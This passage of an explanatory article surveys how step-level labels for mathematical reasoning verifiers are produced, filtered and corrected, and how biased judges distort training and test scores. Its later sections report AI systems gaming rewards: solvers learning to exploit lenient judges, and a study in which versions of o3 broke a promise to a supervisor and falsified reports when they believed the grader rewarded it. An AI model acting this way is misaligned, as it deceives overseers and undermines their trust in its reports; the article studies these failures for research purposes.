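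The human labels gave much better results with less than a third as many solutions, all to MATH problems. But this part of the comparison isn't controlled. PRM800K has different problems and solutions, OpenAI picked many of the solutions because they were wrong but convincing, and the labels stop at the first error, which is the convention ProcessBench tests. These differences could explain some of the ten-point lead over the judge's labels, though the smaller size and narrower range of the human data would have reduced that lead.

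The judge was also far from the best available, with an F1 of 61.2 on this test compared with 87.9 for o1-mini, so a stronger judge might give a different result. The ranking also depends on the test. When the verifiers trained on the Qwen data and on PRM800K had to pick one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted, those trained on rollout labels came first and those trained on human labels came last, though only one percentage point separated them.

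### Random and systematic errors

Whether wrong labels do lasting harm depends on how they are distributed. With enough data, a verifier trained in the usual way learns the average label for each kind of step it can distinguish. If a labeller gets 20% of its labels wrong at random, sound steps have an average label of 0.8 and wrong steps 0.2. A verifier that learns these averages can separate the two perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. Random errors like these make training less efficient, but more data can average them out.

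On Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was a lenient judge, accepting 97% of sound steps and 85% of wrong ones. If such a judge misses errors at random, its labels average 0.97 for sound steps and 0.85 for wrong ones, and a verifier trained on them learns those averages as scores. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts both kinds of step, but one of 0.9 still separates them. If the judge catches arithmetic slips but always accepts unproven claims, the verifier learns to score unproven claims as highly as sound steps. More labels from the same judge only make the verifier more confident in those scores. Real judges are at least partly like this, since many of the errors they overlook are missing justifications.

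Placing labels at random can also create a systematic error. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) trained verifiers on sets of 40,000 labelled solutions, each set using a different method to locate the error in solutions with wrong answers. The verifier trained on labels from a binary search for the first error scored an F1 of 40.7 on ProcessBench. A search that used less compute, starting where the solver's uncertainty rose most and confirming the error by sampling, gave 40.3. Choosing the step at random gave 23.5.

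The random version does badly because its labels still depend on each step's position. In a ten-step solution with a wrong answer, if each step is equally likely to be chosen as the first error and every step from there on is labelled "incorrect", the third step gets that label 30% of the time and the ninth 90%, whatever they contain. A larger dataset would teach the verifier these percentages more precisely.

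Han and colleagues' sets share another systematic error. The researchers took problems from MATH and labelled every step as correct when a solution reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the checkers found a flawed step in 11.9% of those on MATH and 43.4% of those on Omni-MATH. Labelling these flawed solutions as entirely correct trains a verifier to accept the reasoning that step labels are supposed to catch.

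All the verifiers in the Qwen comparison were poor at finding wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels located 38.2% of the errors, the one trained on the judge's labels located 26.2%, and the two trained on rollout labels located 22.2% and 3.8%.

### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. Their consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the judge and the hard rollout labels place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A verifier trained on these had an F1 of 46.3, practically the same as the 46.5 of one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set. Filtering reduced the compute needed for training but not for labelling, since both methods still had to label every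 solution.

The results were much better on a larger set of 3 million solutions, half of which remained after filtering. Filtering raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, but only to 49.3 with soft labels.

Increasing the unfiltered data from 860,000 to 3 million solutions barely changed the score, which went from 40.1 to 40.2. Increasing the filtered data from 350,000 to 1.5 million raised the score from 46.3 to 66.5. This fits the idea that rollout labels contain mostly systematic errors, which more data can't average out. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a verifier trained on the judge's labels alone for all 3 million solutions. Without that result, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from agreement and how much from having more labels that the judge approved.

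The difference between hard and soft labels has a simpler explanation. When the two methods agree on the first error, the hard rollout labels up to that point are identical to the judge's labels. Filtering removes solutions but doesn't change the soft labels of the remaining ones. If the solver reaches the right answer to a hard problem in three of eight attempts from a correct step, that step keeps a label of 0.375, and the verifier is trained to give correct steps on hard problems low scores. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the measured share is typically off by about 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues give similar reasons, and suggest that the unfiltered labels were too noisy for the difference to show.

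They also tested how many completions must succeed before a hard label counts a step as correct. On the unfiltered data, requiring one success in eight worked as well as any other rule, and stricter requirements steadily lowered F1, to 29.5 at the strictest. Wrongly rejecting sound steps evidently did more harm than accepting wrong steps from which the solver had recovered.

Consensus filtering seems to have removed much of the judge's leniency. The Qwen group's 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on labels filtered this way, located 55.2% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, compared with 36.6% for the judge. It passed 83.0% of the correct solutions, compared with 90.9% for the judge. The filter can have this effect because an error that the judge misses often stops the solver from reaching the answer. The two methods then disagree, and the filter discards the solution.

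The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make. Suppose a solution states a true lemma without proving it. A judge may fill in the proof and accept the step. The solver can use the lemma to reach the right answer, so the rollout label is also "correct". This is a serious problem for olympiad proofs, where the missing argument may be the main difficulty. The method also doesn't work on problems without a final answer to check.

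Filtering also discards some good labels. In the cosine example, a judge that correctly rejects paragraph 2 disagrees with the rollout labels, which put the error in paragraph 3, so the filter would discard the solution. The remaining data therefore contains fewer examples of mistakes that a solver can recover from.

### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives the judge an easier task. For each completion that reaches the right answer, the judge decides whether a later step explicitly revises or contradicts the step being labelled. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, both successful completions from paragraph 2 withdrew the false rule, so the score for the step containing it drops from 2 of 8 to 0 of 8, and the first error is now labelled at the right step. The check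 would miss a completion that recovers without mentioning the mistake, or one in which a second error happens to cancel the first.

Recognising a retraction doesn't take much mathematical skill, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 14 billion. For the solver used in training, the correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps. The verifier's ProcessBench F1 still rose from 30.4 to 44.3, so which labels are wrong seems to matter more than how many are wrong.

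The researchers then had the verifier score its own training data, replaced each label that differed too much from the verifier's score, and trained it again. Three rounds of this raised F1 to 57.4. The procedure can fix a label that is inconsistent with the labels of similar steps. It shouldn't be able to fix an error that the verifier has already learned, because the verifier's score then agrees with the wrong label.

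In one of their examples, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly gets 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The verifier trained on plain rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. The one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6, and the score fell to 35.8 after the extra rounds.

Ding and colleagues correct rollout labels without a judge. They measure how often the solver gets each problem right from scratch and drop the problems on which it does badly. Rollouts tend to detect an error slightly too late, so Ding and colleagues keep hard labels for most steps but use soft ones for the two steps before the detected error. They divide each soft label by the solver's success rate on the problem, capping the result at 1, so that a step doesn't lose credit just because the problem is hard.

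Suppose the solver gets the cosine problem right in 75% of fresh attempts. The sound paragraph 1 then scores 0.75/0.75 = 1, and the false rule in paragraph 2 scores 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. A verifier trained on 197,000 solutions labelled this way reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for the verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels. But it passed only 53.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the verifier trained on human labels. The method still has the usual weakness of rollout labels on hard problems, which the average F1 doesn't show.

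The gain may also depend on the solver and the choice of problems. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the corrections to Math-Shepherd's solutions with an older solver, and F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1. They were testing a rival to their own method, but they followed the published correction procedure.

Their own method does without step labels. The verifier estimates, after each step, the probability p_t that the solution already contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong:

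P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α)

Steps that seem more likely to be wrong get larger weights. With α = 1 and estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is about 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. A smaller α brings P closer to the highest estimate. The verifier therefore has to learn on its own which steps explain the wrong answers.

On the same solutions, this method, which used only the final answers, reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's rollout-based step labels. But Jia and colleagues chose α using the human labels in one part of ProcessBench, which helped their method somewhat. Like Han and colleagues, they must assume that a right answer means sound reasoning, which they acknowledge is sometimes false. In a separate experiment, they avoided this assumption by using PRM800K's human labels, reduced to whether each solution contained any error.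 The resulting verifier did nearly as well as one trained on every human step label.

### Training a judge on rollout labels

The verifiers described so far give a score without explaining it. Xiong and colleagues instead trained a judge, StepWiser, to write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the step's rollout label and 0 when it didn't.

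Besides the usual rule, which accepts a step if any completion succeeds, they also tried labelling steps by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate before it. One version accepts a step only if the ratio of the two is above a threshold, such as 0.8. In the cosine example, the false rule lowers the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25. The ratio is 0.33, so the step gets the label "incorrect" even though the solver sometimes recovers. But chance can lower the ratio too. If 12 of 16 completions succeed before a sound step and 9 of 16 after it, the ratio is 0.75 and the step also gets the label "incorrect".

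Another version takes the success rate and adds a multiple of the change in the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. With these labels, StepWiser reached a ProcessBench F1 of 61.9, while an ordinary verifier trained on the same kind of labels reached 39.7. StepWiser scored 53.8 with the usual rule and 60.5 with the ratio. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores 32.6 when only prompted to judge.

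The gap between 39.7 and 61.9 shows that label quality wasn't the only thing that limited the ordinary verifier. Written reasoning accounts for part of the gap. With the ratio labels, removing the written analysis but keeping reinforcement learning lowered F1 from 60.5 to 47.9. A judge that has to work through the mathematics may be less able to imitate labels with no mathematical basis, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

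The balance between positive and negative labels mattered just as much. Under the usual rule, 70.2% of the labels from the smaller solver were "correct", and in early experiments the judge could earn a high reward by accepting nearly every step. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded positive examples until the two labels were equally common. When they skipped this balancing with the ratio labels, F1 also fell to 47.9 and the judge became strongly biased towards accepting steps, even though only 56.5% of those labels were positive. Accurate labels could cause the same problem, since most of the human labels in PRM800K are positive too.

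## What happens when a model is rewarded by a biased judge

A verifier that picks the best of several finished solutions has to catch only the mistakes the solver model already makes. In reinforcement learning, its verdicts also change which mistakes the solver makes. The solver writes solutions, a judge or verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of step, the solver learns to write more of them. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work well. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

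### How a verdict becomes a reward

One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Yang and colleagues describe it, the solver writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the text in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Suppose a judge accepts three of four solutions, one of them by mistake. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, each accepted solution has an advantage of about 0.58 and the rejected one has −1.73. The flawed solution gets as much reinforcement as each of the two sound ones.

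Step rewards let credit vary within a solution. One rule credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. In the cos 568° solution, an accurate judge that gave one point per correct paragraph would score the four paragraphs 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the first would get a credit of 2 and the second a credit of 1.

The solver can exploit this rule even when every verdict is right. It could add a paragraph restating that cosine repeats every 360°, which is true and earns another point. Rewarding the share of correct steps doesn't fully prevent this, since ten trivial paragraphs would raise the share from 2 of 4 to 12 of 14. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the length of steps can distort rewards too.

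### When assertion pays better than argument

A hypothetical solver can either argue carefully for a step or assert it confidently and move on. For simplicity, this example assumes that its arguments are always sound and its assertions are always wrong. The judge usually accepts both, but arguing takes more effort. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Sound argument | Confident assertion |
|---|---|---|
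| Chance that the judge accepts it | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cost in effort | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average net reward | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours assertion whenever the difference in acceptance is smaller than the difference in effort. Here the differences are 0.15 and 0.20, so it favours assertion. It would favour argument only if the judge caught more than 25% of the assertions. Pandit and colleagues found that on Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 caught 14% of wrong steps and GPT-5 caught 79%. At those rates, and with the same difference in effort, training would favour assertion if GPT-4.1 were the judge and argument if GPT-5 were.

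Suppose that 5% of the solver's steps are assertions at the start, and that each round of training multiplies the share of each habit by its average net reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Assertions make up 45% of the steps after 40 rounds and 93% after 80. The share of accepted steps that are wrong rises from 4% to 41% and then to 92%, because the solver writes far more wrong steps and the judge still misses 80% of them. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so anyone watching only that figure would see an improvement.

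This result depends on effort carrying a penalty. Without one, argument would beat assertion by 0.95 to 0.80, so a lenient judge can still train a good solver where sound work is easy. The penalty might come from an explicit deduction for length or a limit on output. It might also come from the risk of error, because a real attempt at a hard proof often contains a mistake that the judge detects, while a vague assertion contains little that the judge could mark as wrong.

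### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step verifiers while developing its reasoning model R1, then dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, the company writes that a model-based verifier "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process.

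DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that compared final answers with known ones, ran programs against tests and checked the output format. R1-Zero, the version trained only this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. This large gain on problems with short answers did not require step labels.

The result is weaker evidence of how step rewards would have performed, because DeepSeek gives no figures for its failed attempts. DeepSeek also warns that these failures don't show the approach can't work. It found such verifiers good at ranking finished answers, which puts much less pressure on the solver than thousands of rounds of training.

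DeepSeek does document one case of reward hacking, though it involved a reward model for helpfulness rather than step labels. The company trained this model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It shuffled the order of the answers when collecting preferences and kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar. When it used the model as a reward, the reward kept rising while the solver's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Removing two well-known biases from the data evidently didn't remove everything that training could exploit. In its final recipe, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the second reinforcement learning stage.

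### Weak judges and the habits they reward

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to write the next turn of a conversation learned to exploit a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote implausibly long replies, reaffirmed details for no reason, asked superfluous questions, offered several replies at once in parentheses, and repeated recent turns word for word. The researchers blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the models then learned new tricks.

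Claude Opus 4.5 was less susceptible to all of these tricks, though it was too expensive to use in training. This is some evidence that stronger judges help. But the models had developed the tricks against the small judge, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have learned from training against Opus.

These replies were poor but not incorrect, since a dialogue has no correct next turn. Long, repetitive working could similarly earn undeserved reward from a weak judge of reasoning. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, so training against them might instead make a solver terse, and perhaps lead it to leave out justification that a proof needs.

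*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures exploitation in mathematics more carefully. Every ten training steps, the solver answers 100 problems twice, and the researchers measure how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. They subtract the rate at the start of training so that the judge's ordinary mistakes don't count as hacking. They consider exploitation to have begun when a particular kind of wrong answer has risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

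To check the method, they built a judge with a deliberate flaw: it accepted any answer that the solver hadn't put in the usual box. A solver seeded with the habit of writing unboxed answers began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, less than 1% of what it had written by then. An unseeded solver wrote 5 unboxed answers among 76,800 and never exploited the flaw.

So a judge's flaw does no harm in training until the solver happens to discover it, which may be why some runs with poor judges go well. A short run without problems is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe for a longer one.

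### Rewarding steps without a judge

A comparison by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, takes the judge out of the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. A program compared each of the solver's calculations with those in a reference solution and paid for the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers also rewarded final answers alone and tried three mixtures:

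reward = λ × step reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward

They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems but examined the reasoning on only 45, and didn't do so for two of the mixtures.

| Weight on steps (λ) | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – |
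| 0 (answers only) | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |

Training with step rewards alone produced correct answers ten percentage points more often than training with answer rewards alone. According to the abstract, it also produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's results show the opposite. After training with step rewards, 22% of solutions had valid reasoning, down from 56% before any training. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions. The solutions also differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for answer rewards.

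One might expect this from rewarding individual calculations, since a solver can get the reward without connecting them into an argument. However, the solver rewarded only for matching steps unexpectedly had the lowest share of them, so the 45 problems may be unrepresentative, or the measure may differ from the reward used in training.

Each condition also had only one training run, so even the ten-point gap is uncertain. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward already included much of the answer reward. The experiment suggests that step rewards can help a weak solver when the labels come from a reliable source, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a lenient judge's labels.

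### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

In the examples so far, a solver only has to repeat what has worked. A more capable model might form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on that belief in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

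The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

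In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needs the tool to complete a programming task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, the gap between the two conditions also grew from the early version to the late one.

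Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, on average across 14 programming tests. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

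The late version was also more sensitive to the grader in both directions, so it was more honest when the grader rewarded honesty. These results concern graders in general, mainly automatic graders of code, rather than step labels. The worry for step labels is that a solver that can accurately predict its judge's decisions could exploit the judge's weaknesses without first finding each one by chance.

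### One model as solver and judge

In self-judging, one model writes the steps and also labels them. This saves the cost of a stronger judge, but the solver and the judge rely on the same knowledge. The model may label a careless slip as wrong when it rereads the step, but if it has learned a false rule, such as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), it will probably both use the rule in its solutions and approve it when judging. Training can then remove the slips while reinforcing the false rule, which is easy to overlook because overall accuracy improves.

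Self-judging has nevertheless produced gains. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model proposes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs and awards a point for each win. Training then makes the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. After three rounds, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 55.9% to 60.6% for one with 72 billion.

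When the models judged whole answers instead, the smaller one improved less, from 51.9% to 53.1%. The larger one rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 55.8% in the last round. That drop is weak evidence that self-judging made the model worse, because it comes entirely from six problems in two competitions with 30 and 40 problems, which count as much in the average as much larger tests. About four-fifths of the larger model's gain from judging steps comes from eight problems. On the MATH collection, judging steps raised the smaller model's score from 69.5% to 73.3% and the larger one's only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

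Comparing steps has one advantage over marking them because the same model wrote all six candidates, so a preference for its own work can't favour any of them. But if all six rest on the same false belief, the model still picks one as best. These models also didn't learn to judge entirely by themselves, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues first trained them on about 4,200 comparisons by OpenAI's o1, keeping only those that agreed with a verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels.

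*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, mostly for open-ended questions in medicine and science. The method estimates how much each token influenced the verdict from the judge's internal calculations, and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. A stronger model graded the results. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 on research questions with this method and 65.9 when each answer got a single reward.

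Freezing the judge stops its standards from drifting along with the solver, but also preserves its blind spots. Dividing the reward could make a bias worse, because a confident phrase that sways the judge's verdict would receive most of the reward, whether or not it adds anything to the argument.

### A second model to check the objections

DeepSeek returned to model-based rewards in November 2025, because proofs have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. The verifier's own reward was highest when its score matched that of a human expert:

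score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this scheme, the verifier earns full reward for giving a flawed proof a low score, even when the flaws it lists don't exist. A solver that relied on those objections would try to fix parts of the proof that were already correct.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the listed flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score with worthless reasons now earns nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

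Checking objections doesn't catch the flaws that a lenient verifier misses. To find those, Shao and colleagues use many independent analyses of each new proof. If enough analyses give the lowest score and pass the second model's check, that score becomes the label. A proof gets full marks only if no analysis finds a valid flaw. The remaining cases go to experts or are left out.

Unlike a majority vote, this can catch errors that the verifier usually misses. If the verifier detects an error in one run out of ten, at least one of 64 independent runs will detect it 99.9% of the time. If the verifier never detects the error, the solution still gets full marks, and the wrong label goes into the next verifier's training data.

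The solver was also biased: when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the solver claims full marks for it and 0.24 if the solver correctly explains why it fails, while a sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

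The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than the paper's comparisons that use DeepSeek's own verifier. They show that a model-based reward can keep working through long training and produce sound proofs, at least with this much checking. But because they test the whole system, we can't tell from them how much the second model contributed.

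### Updating the judge and checking the outcome

Before training the solver again in each cycle, DeepSeek also retrained its verifier on new proofs whose errors were hard for the old verifier to catch. In the invented example with two habits, suppose someone improves the judge after round 40 so that it catches 40% of assertions instead of 20%. The net reward for assertion falls from 0.75 to 0.55, and within 12 more rounds assertions fall back below 5% of steps. The solver may still develop another habit that the new judge accepts, as happened with the filters in the dialogue experiment.

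Retraining the judge takes a lot of resources and needs new labels that the solver hasn't influenced. The resources required were one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding retraining in R1. In DeepSeek's last two cycles, automatic labels replaced all human ones, and the company reports that spot checks agreed well with experts. Yang and colleagues warn that solvers and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. Spot checks by people are one protection against this, if they include proofs the verifier has passed.

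When a problem has a known answer, developers can combine step rewards with a check of the final answer. Suppose the judge's verdict and the answer check each count for half of the reward in the example, and sound arguments lead to the right answer 90% of the time. Argument then earns a net reward of 0.675, while assertion earns 0.60 if it leads to the right answer half the time. If assertion leads to the right answer more than 65% of the time, it again earns more than argument. The answer check therefore helps most where bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, and least on familiar problems whose answers a solver can guess.

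Palandye and colleagues' results give some support for combining the two rewards. With 90% of the weight on steps, the solver was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than with step rewards alone, but 60% of its solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 22%. With only 10% of the weight on steps, it did worse than with no step reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but they ran each mixture only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

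A judge can also check the final answer when correct answers vary in wording. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, rewarded a Qwen reasoning model only when a judge found its answer to a factual question equivalent to the known answer. Ordinary GRPO with this reward raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 18.9% to 23.6%, and their own method raised it to 28.3%. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this kind of judging as robust against reward hacking when answers are short. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges can accept empty answers even when given the correct one, and that a training run collapsed as a result.

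## How biased labels distort test scores, and how to correct them

Researchers often measure a model's reasoning by the share of its steps that a judge accepts, so test results depend on the judge's error rates as well as on the model.

### How a judge's errors shift a score

A judge accepts most of a model's correct steps and some of its wrong ones, so:

observed share = true share × acceptance rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − catch rate)

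On Hard2Verify, where 58% of the steps are correct, GPT-4.1 accepts 98.2% of the correct steps and catches 14.1% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 93.1% of all steps. Anyone relying on its verdicts would think that about 7% of the steps were wrong, when 42% are. GPT-5, a much better judge, accepts about 64% of all steps.

A lenient judge also makes models look more alike. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a model with 40% correct steps would score about 91% and one with 80% would score about 96%. Any real gap between two models shrinks by a factor of

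J = acceptance rate + catch rate − 1

which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. GPT-4.1's is 0.12 and GPT-5's is 0.73.

A judge's errors can raise or lower a model's test score, depending on the model's true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones, it overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above. By the same calculation, the crossover is 79% when GPT-5 is the judge and 98% when GPT-4.1 is, so GPT-4.1 would overstate almost any model's score.

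These shifts preserve the ranking of the models if the judge treats them all alike. Suppose instead that it accepts 95% of the correct steps from models A and B, but catches 60% of A's errors and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's prose is more polished. If 65% of A's steps and 60% of B's are correct, the judge accepts 76% of A's steps and 81% of B's, so B scores five points higher even though it is the worse model. Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts could also distort the ranking of real models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

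### Testing with the judge that supplied the training labels

The distortion can grow during training if the same judge, or a closely related model, supplies both the training labels and the test verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts every correct step and catches half of the wrong ones. A solver with 70% correct steps then scores 85%. Training against this judge might teach the solver to replace each error the judge catches with one it misses. The score would then rise to 100%, while the share of correct steps would stay at 70%. This is an extreme case of the mutual adaptation that Yang and colleagues warn about.

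The same circularity can inflate a verifier's score. If the training and test labels come from the same judge, a verifier that reproduces all of that judge's labels, including the mistakes, gets a perfect score. Human labels on a sample of the trained model's own steps are a better check than a second judge, which may share the first one's mistakes.

### What final answers hide

Researchers can avoid using a judge by scoring only final answers, but this counts solutions with unsound reasoning as successes. In ProcessBench, the reasoning was unsound in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K and 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their twelve solver models was much worse than the others, so problem difficulty seems to matter more than the choice of model.

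Those solver models date from 2024, before most reasoning models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems with final answers. The models got 117 right, or 80.1%, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of these. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

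These figures depend heavily on the labelling rule. Guo and colleagues reject any solution with a logical gap, including one that guesses a general result from a few examples. Yeadon and colleagues count only false claims as errors, and they found flawed reasoning behind a right answer in just a tenth of their physics solutions. Answer scores on hard problems therefore overstate how often the reasoning is sound, by an amount that depends on how much justification one expects.

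### Why best-of-N flatters weak verifiers

Best-of-8 tests, in which a verifier picks the best of eight solutions, also usually score only the final answer. Suppose one of the eight is the solution about Sam's bread, in which two mistakes cancel, and the other seven have errors and wrong answers. A verifier that misses the two mistakes may pick the bread solution and be marked correct, while one that finds every error has no basis for ranking that solution above the others.

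Zhang and colleagues' verifier trained on rollout labels scored 65.9% on best-of-8, compared with 65.3% for those trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for those trained on human labels. The order was reversed on ProcessBench.

These small differences depend on how the step scores are combined. The figures above come from multiplying them. When Zhang and colleagues used each solution's lowest step score instead, the verifier trained on human labels and the one trained on the judge's labels both scored 65.6%, and the one trained on rollout labels dropped to 64.1%. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no verifier, scored 66.2%.

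Another result from Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence that best-of-8 is a poor measure of how well a model judges steps. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which gives one score to a whole solution, got 68.9% on best-of-8, almost the same as the 69.3% of their best step verifier. But when they used both models to locate errors in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B got a balanced F1 score of 38.9 and the step verifier got 78.3.

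Some step verifiers behave much like answer checkers. For four of the eleven verifiers studied, the lowest step score in the solutions they picked fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. Developers who tune a verifier for best-of-N may make it more like an answer checker without noticing. Best-of-N is a reasonable test for someone who only wants more right answers, but a verifier's ability to find errors needs a separate test.

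### Benchmarks with errors written by a model

Testing how well a model finds errors requires solutions with known errors, and having a model write the errors is much cheaper than having experts look for natural ones. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of error, such as a circular argument, a missing condition or a confident false statement. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels.

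Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases. They accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. If the sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 cases could still be faulty. People taking the test scored 83.8 and the best model 68.8, and doubtful labels probably explain some of the gap between these scores and 100.

The benchmark also counts unnecessary steps as errors, even when they are true. Qwen's largest step verifier scored 73.7 on statements that contradict known facts but only 50.4 on redundancy. It was trained to judge correctness, so the second score is a poor measure of how well it does that.

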